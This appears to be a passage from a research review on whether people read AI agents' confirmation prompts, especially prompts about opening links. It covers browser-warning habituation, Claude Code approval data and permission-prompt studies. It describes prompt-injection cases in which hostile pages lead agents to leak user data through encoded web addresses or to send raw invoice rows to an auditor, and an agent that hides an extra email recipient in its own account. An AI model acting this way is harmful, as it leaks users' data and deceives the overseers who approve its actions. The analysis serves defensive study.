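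Wong, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied constructed addresses more directly in *Skim*. They recorded the address patterns of websites in advance and had a small model fill them in. For "find the cheapest blue headphones under $100", their system writes an Amazon address containing the search words, price limit and sort order. If the result fails a check, an ordinary browsing agent takes over from the page already reached. Skim reduced the median cost per task by a factor of 1.9 and the time by about a third, with no loss of accuracy. Part of the saving came from using a cheaper model and loading pages without a full browser, so the addresses alone probably save less.

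Wong and colleagues also found that in the median task, two thirds of a browsing agent's steps only moved it from page to page. The agent can skip many of those steps by opening addresses directly. Their system checks each value against a pattern before putting it in the address, as a strict address-building tool would. The check is there to prevent mistakes, but similar checks could also keep private data out of addresses.

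In *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), agents explored a site beforehand and turned functions such as search into reusable tools, replacing clicks with a parameterised address where they could. Agents with the full system needed 1.3 to 1.4 times fewer steps on average. That figure reflects the combined effect of the addresses and other improvements, including a better way of reading pages.

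An agent can also write a wrong address with no attacker involved. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) describes a search for young male English Spot rabbits available for adoption in Chicago. An agent that knew the site's address pattern reached the right list in one step instead of about a dozen clicks on filters. Another agent guessed the pattern for the city wrongly, and a third landed in a different country. Both recovered after looking at the page, but the paper reports that direct navigation in its system fails mainly when the agent invents an address with several parameters. An agent that doesn't notice the mistake can confidently report results from the wrong page. Refusing to open the address would sometimes prevent this error, but only by accident.

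Mostafa and Saha limit their agent to the target site and a few supporting ones, partly to stop it from falling back on a search engine whenever a task gets hard. They also find that direct navigation works best once the agent has seen the site's address pattern in use. For the flight comparison, a browser agent could fill in the form once, read the resulting address, and change the airports and dates for the other 23 searches. That would take one prompt if approval covered the whole site, but if each unverified address needed its own prompt, the agent would still have to ask about nearly every search.

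## What browser warnings show about repeated prompts

Twenty-four prompts during one flight comparison protect the user only if the user keeps reading them, and OpenAI doubts that people do. Researchers have studied this problem for longer in web browsers, which warn people before they open a potentially dangerous page. Browser warnings differ from prompts about an agent's links in several ways, so they are only indirect evidence.

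People might click through a warning because of habituation, meaning they have seen it so often that they barely notice it. In that case, showing it less often or changing its appearance should help. They might instead notice it and reasonably conclude that it is nearly always wrong, in which case the vendor needs to raise fewer false alarms. Or they might not understand it, and clearer text could help.

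### How often people click through

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how users responded to 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013, using statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user continued to the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the page may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
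| Phishing (the page may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings, so they don't ignore every warning. Both browsers took these warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that was very rarely wrong. Certificate warnings are much less reliable, because the browser usually can't distinguish an attacker intercepting the connection from a site owner who misconfigured the site.

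Chrome users saw about 16.7 million certificate warnings, compared with 6.4 million of the other two kinds together. Habituation to the more frequent warnings would produce the same pattern as people working out which warnings to trust.

The gap between the two browsers on certificate warnings is partly due to how often each one repeated them. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50 percent, and Chrome nine in ten, or 90 percent, for the same behavior. Similarly, an agent product that prompts for every address will probably record a higher approval rate than one that prompts once per site, even if its users are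 no more careless.

Chrome also did not let people bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where users might have been more cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Some users evidently read the warnings. Chrome's certificate warning explained what was wrong, and people clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the explanation out of its main warning, and the type of error made little difference to how often people clicked through.

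But people also clicked fastest through the error they saw most, the untrusted-issuer warning. Users clicked through about half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer produces the same warning every time.

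### What repetition does to attention

Brain scans give the most direct evidence of habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Activity fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

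In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes daily over a five-day working week. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 20 warnings that appeared four times unchanged and another 20 that appeared in four different styles. Their brains responded less as a warning was repeated, and the response partly recovered overnight. The average number of points their eyes rested on fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth.

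Looking less at a familiar warning needn't lead to worse decisions, since people may recognise it sooner. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three Android apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. The students were told to reject any app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day.

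At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the forbidden requests. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55 percent, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76 percent.

The students had shown that they knew the rules, so misunderstanding can't easily explain the fall. More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, so they weren't nearly always false alarms. The students might have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules, or become bored with the study. But both groups had the same experience in those respects, so the 21-point difference between them most likely came from the design of the warnings. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings could have any of these causes.

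*Harder to Ignore* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) compared four rates of exposure to a dialog. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, more frequent exposure cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change in the message.

### Making people look

When people stop noticing a warning, the software can make them interact with the part that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this by paying people online to review three games. The third game was on the researchers' own site, which appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. Some participants saw an installation dialog that named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros for the o's.

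The researchers tried several ways of drawing attention to the publisher's name. In one version, the user had to move the mouse across the name before the install button worked. Another made the user retype the name, and a third revealed its letters gradually over four seconds. The user could always cancel without doing any of this. The researchers' preferred designs cut the share of people who made the riskier choice by up to half.

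In another experiment, people saw the same dialog many times with irrelevant text in one field, and then essential information appeared there. People whose dialog forced them to attend to the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary dialog. Vance and colleagues report that only 14 percent of people in this experiment noticed the change immediately. If that figure is for the ordinary dialog, even tripling it would leave most people missing the information.

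Prompts that force people to pay attention also take up their time. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected the retyping version to be quite annoying and thought it might suit decisions with severe consequences. Few people would put up with retyping part of an address for each of 24 flight searches, especially if all 24 were harmless.

Extra clicks don't seem to make people reconsider. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's click-through rate was higher. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84 percent of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then click whatever is needed to carry it out. Asking "Are you sure?" after an agent's link prompt would probably change few decisions.

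### What people understand

Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings, and Firefox recorded no clicks on its "Technical Details" link. An explanation behind a link is therefore unlikely to help many people, however well written it is.

In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe that some people don't really understand the risk, while experts sometimes understand a warning and still consider it unimportant. Akhawe and Felt found a possible sign of such dismissal by experts in Firefox. Linux users, who are probably more technical on average, clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users, though Linux gives no extra protection against a page that tricks people into typing their password.

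*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as real warnings appeared, to learn why people ignore or obey them. Users had many reasons, which depended on the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, dominated, and the researchers concluded that further progress would require fixing many smaller misunderstandings.

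This finding seems to conflict with the brain scans and the app experiment, but the methods measure different things. People who click automatically may not realize it and may give a sensible reason when surveyed, so the survey could understate habituation. But people in the experiments saw far more warnings than most people normally see in a browser, and browser makers had improved their designs by 2018. People may respond well to an occasional clear warning and still stop noticing one that appears several times a day.

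### When ignoring a warning makes sense

In 2009 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often being rational. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compares the harm that advice prevents with the effort it demands. Only the victims suffer the harm, but everyone has to make the effort, usually every day. Advice is worthwhile only if

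cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

If an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user more than a second a day takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley applied this to reading web addresses to spot fake sites. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage then, 33 cents paid for less than three minutes of work, so reading addresses would have to take each person less than three minutes a year to be worth the time. If all 180 million adults spent a minute a day on it, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage.

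He was even harsher about certificate warnings. As far as he could tell, nearly all of them were false alarms, and he knew of no evidence that one had ever protected anyone. Fake sites at the time mostly avoided the warning by having no certificate at all. But he didn't conclude that browsers should abandon certificates. A check can catch almost nothing because it deters attacks, and this may also be true of a check on an agent's links.

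The same reasoning gives a rough cost for link prompts. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 concerns a real leak and each takes five seconds to read. People then have to spend 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to catch one leak. These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how many of the prompts are false alarms:

| Prompts that concern a real leak | Reading time per leak caught if people spot every leak | If they spot half |
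|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | 28 hours | 56 hours |

Five seconds is fairly generous, given that nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings did so within 1.5 seconds.

Spending 2.8 hours to prevent a leak is worthwhile if an attacker would otherwise get a company's customer records, but not if the attacker would learn only the user's home town. Somebody who sees ten prompts a day would encounter a real leak about every 200 days, after roughly 2,000 harmless prompts, and by then would have learned not to expect one.

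If a model resists more of the hostile instructions it reads, fewer confirmation prompts will concern real leaks, but the hotel and flight searches will produce as many false alarms as before. The user will be safer overall but will have less reason to read each prompt.

Herley's argument is weaker for agents. He assumes that people have a reasonable sense of the actual risk, partly because they see what happens when they ignore advice. But someone who approves an address that leaks data may see nothing wrong, because the agent can still return a good answer. They could then be wrong to believe that the prompts are always false alarms. Herley also notes that banks generally refunded victims of online fraud, but a refund can't undo the disclosure of a medical problem. At work, the employee spends time reading the prompts while the employer may suffer most of the loss from a leak, so approving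 without reading can be sensible for the employee but bad for the company.

If most prompts are false alarms, the obvious remedy is to ask less often, for example by remembering the user's answer. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt argue that a browser ideally wouldn't keep repeating the same warning, because people who believe it is false will lose trust in the browser. Among eight major browsers, they found four policies on how long to remember a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is letting the user approve a whole site once.

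### How far this applies to links

A malware warning is based on evidence of danger, because the site is on a list of harmful ones, while a prompt about an unverified link appears only because evidence is missing. People who understand this difference should take the link prompt less seriously, and they would usually be right to do so.

Certificate warnings are a closer comparison, because the browser has failed to confirm something and often can't determine the cause. If people treat link prompts similarly, the click-through rate might be nearer to the 33 and 70 percent for certificate warnings than to the 7 to 23 percent for malware and phishing warnings. It could well be higher, because a secure site without a valid certificate is at least a little odd, while nobody would expect a public index to contain a flight search for one particular day.

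People may also find link prompts easier to judge than certificate warnings, which require a knowledge of network security that most people lack. With a link prompt, they can compare the address with what they asked for, if they can read the data in it. They may also be less attached to the page than someone who meets a browser warning, who has usually already decided to visit the site. The agent chose the page and can often look for another.

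Link prompts probably appear too often for users to keep checking them carefully. The students in the app experiment became much less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, and one flight comparison could produce five times that many prompts in a few minutes.

People may ignore even their first link prompt after dismissing many other messages. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people online to classify pictures of Batman as animated or photographic. Some saw a security warning after the first picture. Others dismissed 14 routine messages about their performance before seeing the warning after the fifteenth picture.

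For a warning that closely resembled the routine messages, the odds of clicking through were 2.6 times as high in the second group, equivalent to the share of people clicking through rising from about 25 to 46 percent. The odds nearly doubled for a somewhat similar warning, though the evidence was statistically weaker. There was no clear change for two warnings that looked quite different. People were also no quicker to dismiss an unrelated image after 14 messages than after none, so tiredness probably wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

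If an agent uses the same layout and buttons for every dialog, someone who has already approved a dozen file edits that day may click through the first link prompt they ever see just as quickly.

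## What studies of confirmation prompts in AI agents show

In 2026, researchers published the first direct measurements of how people answer AI agents' confirmation prompts. Nearly all of them concern coding agents, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether people read prompts about opening links. Coding agents are still useful for studying prompt fatigue because they ask for permission so often.

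### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026, a week before it began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

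Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent).

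| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. People might read commands more carefully if they saw only the few that auto mode let through, but the experiment didn't test that.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed about the same throughout.

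Approval fatigue could explain why refusals fell from 17 to 5 percent, but it can't easily explain why testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts from earlier work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. If so, showing fewer prompts might only bring refusals back up to 17 percent, leaving most dangerous commands approved.

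Factors other than the number of prompts could also explain the fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make each swap, or how many testers were in the late group. If hasty testers got through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them. Paid testers may also hurry towards the end of a session, however many prompts they have seen. And a command that deletes files may be easier to notice among the simple steps at the start of a task than among the commands near its end. Auto mode's steady rate suggests that the late commands themselves weren't harder to recognise, though the surrounding work could still have misled a person.

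Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells auto mode, the alternative to manual review, and promotes it as a way to leave its models running for hours. The experiment also favoured a strict reviewer, since one that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate comes from a separate test. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so wide that a somewhat favourable choice of commands probably wouldn't reverse it. Developers protecting their own files might do better than the testers did.

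### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. By August, the rate was 97 percent. Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

When most prompts are harmless, a high approval rate shows very little about how carefully people review them. Suppose that five of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A reviewer who rejects those five and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.5 percent, only half a point below that of someone who approves everything without looking. In OpenAI's own example, its reviewing agent for Codex approved 713 of 720 actions, or 99 percent, and boredom can't explain that rate.

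Claude Code's users therefore refuse more often than that tireless reviewer did. Many of their refusals probably have nothing to do with danger, since a developer may refuse an action because they want the task done another way.

It is also hard to tell why approvals rose from 93 to 97 percent in five months, which cut refusals by more than half. People may have paid less attention. Anthropic also released more capable models in that time, and their requests may have deserved fewer refusals.

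Anthropic contrasts the 97 percent with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan for approval. They reject 39 percent of plans, so they clearly don't accept whatever it shows them. However, users may disagree with a plan's approach, and rejecting the plan can be an ordinary way to ask for changes. They could therefore read plans and permission prompts with equal care and still reject far more plans.

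The experiment is more informative because a careful reviewer would have refused every swapped command. Testers refused 13.6 percent of them, while ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all prompts. If the two groups are roughly comparable, people notice some of the dangerous commands. After 50 prompts, though, testers refused about 5 percent of the swapped commands. That is close to the ordinary users' rate, as would be expected if testers had almost stopped telling dangerous commands from routine ones.

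### Turning the prompts off

Many people turn off at least some prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share was growing by about five points every five weeks. At some point, 62 percent of users had either skipped permission checks entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

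These figures are better evidence than approval rates that people find the prompts a burden, but they don't show that people had stopped reading them. Somebody could read every prompt for a month, find them all harmless and sensibly decide to turn the prompts off. But a rule that allows all Python programs permits far more than the actions that person has reviewed.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such decisions go wrong. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

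Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set up automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough; a few had both problems. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Most of the 105 therefore involved automatic approval, so those users saw no prompt they could have ignored. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue from answering hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but a report of lost files usually can't show why the user had changed a setting.

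The reports also can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because people post about the agent that wiped their drive but seldom about the prompt that stopped one from doing so. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's mistakes to 168, so the user's review wasn't the most common factor.

Anthropic tried to compare harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

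This supports the experiment, but not very strongly. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be lower there even if auto mode had prevented nothing.

### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. In addition, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with requests over time.

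One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, which is time pressure more than habituation.

Attention faded more for some requests than for others. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Users might also look more carefully at a request to open an unfamiliar domain, but probably not at a hotel search on a familiar site.

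Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. This matters for products that offer to remember an approved site, because someone who has clicked "allow" ten times may be tired of being asked and may not especially trust the site.

These results are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the share of people who have become less careful is probably higher than they found. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

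The closest survey evidence on web addresses comes from Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In August and September 2026, they asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. For access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools, 36 percent said often or very often, the highest share of the seven. The lowest was 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

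In URL-based exfiltration, this means users give the least attention to the network request, which is the step that leaks the data. Reading a sensitive file exposes nothing to an outsider until the agent sends the contents somewhere. In the simplest attack, the user's email address is already in the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to ask to read it, and only the network request could trigger a prompt.

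Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, so the difference doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that a general warning about leaks would make people read link prompts.

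Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that developers review requests less closely as more of them appear in a session. A survey of usual habits can't settle that, so Anthropic's experiment remains the main evidence for it.

### Reviewers who grow more approving

The experiment followed people for one session, while *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months of 2025 as they reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that someone reviews before it is accepted. Each person reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews.

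Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Overall, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest didn't change. The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

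In the same projects, approval of agents' changes rose during the first half of the year while approval of changes written by people fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, so the trend probably isn't due to their becoming easier to review.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable. They may have had too much to review, which would fit the rise in the median wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped looking closely. The researchers favour this third explanation, habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents more would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

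That argument seems weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however carefully they looked, and it's sensible to spend less time checking work that has proved reliable. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, the same figures could reflect reviewers responding well to better work. The study therefore shows that approval rose with experience, but not that reviewers missed more faults.

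Usage data from Claude Code allow a more favourable reading of how experience changes people. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, against 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw Claude, but did so by watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each step.

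Watching can work well for code, because a developer can often undo a bad edit, but it works poorly for web addresses, because the user sees a strange page only after the data has been sent. Users also interrupted mainly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

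### People who don't write software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who may have little in common with developers approving shell commands. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, including 11 that were necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

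In one version, 34 people with no professional background in software had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

Several differences between the studies could explain it. Each prompt in Yan's study described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so refusing was a normal part of the task, whereas the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was one exception among many routine prompts. Yan's whole study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to test long-term fatigue, and no real money or data was at stake.

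People's answers also varied with the action. Only 21 percent allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, and 35 percent let it read recent bank transactions. But 88 percent let it call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked for the call. People seem to have approved extra steps that looked helpful. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction on a web page that presents the attacker's link as a necessary part of the task.

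Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that saw every action.

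Reducing prompts from 18 to 11 didn't by itself make people more sceptical of the ones that remained, as it should have if the number of prompts were all that mattered. Yan can't say why. The participants with fewer prompts saw only actions that they had already chosen to decide case by case, so the groups weren't answering the same set of questions. Perhaps having set rules made people feel that the dangerous cases were under control.

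### From commands to links

The closest studies of browsing agents don't test link prompts either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves and watched a playback of OpenAI's browsing agent Operator doing eight others. They let the playback continue to approve an action and skipped to object. The study was about manipulative page designs, not private data in web addresses. In *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), Irshad, Mughees and colleagues built a confirmation prompt for a browser agent and tested it in 24 scenarios, but software answered the prompt in place of a person. Their results can show whether the prompt describes an action correctly, but not whether anyone would read it.

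Applying the coding results to links therefore requires guessing how the differences between them, such as how often prompts appear, would affect the results. Someone who mostly reads news through ChatGPT might see a link prompt once a week, so the closer comparison would be the 17 percent that testers caught early in a session. Comparing flights across three booking sites could produce up to 72 prompts, and testers caught about 5 percent after the first 50.

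In ChatGPT's dialog, users are also asked whether a link is safe, while users of coding agents are usually asked only whether to go ahead. The question about safety may attract more attention at first. Unlike the paid testers, users have their own data at stake, but they also have a reason to hurry, such as a trip to book.

Prompts to open a link could be easier to judge than prompts to run a command, because a traveller can compare an address with the trip they asked for without knowing how to program.

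But the commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, while a web address that leaks data may not be. If the agent has encoded the data, someone who reads every character of the address may still be unable to tell the data from the codes in a real booking site's links.

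## Whether a clearer prompt would help people judge a link

People may approve bad requests because they see too many prompts or because the prompts leave out what matters. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to both explanations, since its testers became less careful during a session but had approved most of the dangerous commands from the start. Seeing fewer prompts does little for someone who can't tell stolen data from a booking code in a link. The two remedies, fewer prompts and more informative ones, also conflict because a prompt that shows more takes longer to read.

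### What a person has to know

To judge a link, a person needs to know four things:

- Who will receive the data.
- Which data the address contains.
- Whether the task needs that data. A flight search needs two airports and a date, but not a passport number.
- Who wrote the explanation on the screen. If a hostile page has misled the agent, the agent's own account of the link may be false.

Compare OpenAI's car search with a version that carries the same city in base64:

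`example.com/car_search/London`

`example.com/car_search/TG9uZG9u`

Anyone can decode the second address with a free tool, but few people would think to try. Honest sites use similar codes for saved searches and page positions, so the code isn't suspicious in itself. OpenAI's link dialog would help much more with the first address:

| What the user needs to know | Readable address | Address with a code |
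|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | The domain, but not any site it redirects to | The same |
| Which data | "London", but not where ChatGPT learned it | Only that the link may contain something from the conversation |
| Whether the task needs it | Not stated, though the user can work it out | Not stated, and the user can't work it out |
| Who wrote the explanation | Apparently OpenAI, in fixed wording | The same |

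The dialog's fixed wording is a strength because a hostile page can't rewrite it. But the model, or whoever misled it, supplies the address shown in the dialog, including the parameter names, so a parameter called `currency` might not contain a currency.

The dialog that OpenAI pictured in January shows only the address. OpenAI's March account may imply that the dialog lists the information being sent. If it does, the second address would be as easy to judge as the first.

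People may misjudge what data a task needs even when they can see the data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should share in made-up situations. Participants often allowed too much or too little.

### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a more informative prompt improves people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

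In the paper's main example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine by itself. A web address containing an encoded email address can look just as harmless.

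| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best-performing interface showed the user's restriction word for word and, just above the buttons, a note that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user then had to decide whether sending it would break the restriction.

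Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts may have helped too, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised facts than with the log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With each interface, people approved seven of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

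With the best interface, people refused 91 unsafe requests, compared with 54 with the short description, but they also refused more harmless requests, 17 of 120 compared with 10. Both kinds of refusal rose by about 70 percent. In ordinary use, where harmless links presumably far outnumber leaks, people using the best interface would therefore stop more leaks but wrongly refuse about as many harmless links for each leak stopped as with the short description. The counts are small, so this is only a rough estimate.

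People took about twice as long to read the fuller prompt. At 33 seconds each, 24 prompts for a flight comparison would take 13 minutes, so using the fuller prompt makes it more important that the agent asks rarely.

The sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were harmful, which gave people good reason to keep checking them. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, but they didn't test this.

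In tests, the software that would have to find the facts for such a prompt detected 107 of 120 violations, including 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. When it didn't compare against the user's own restriction, it caught only 30 of those 80, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning that a link may contain something from the conversation is probably a poor substitute for checking the link against what the user asked for.

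### Who describes the request

More detail doesn't help if the agent supplies it and the agent is wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares an agent's own description of an action with a card that trusted software generates from the action itself. In one case, a user asks the agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent also blind-copies an outsider. The agent's description mentions only the boss, while the card lists both recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

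No people took part in this study. The approvers were 15 language models and several simulated users whose error rates the researchers had assumed.

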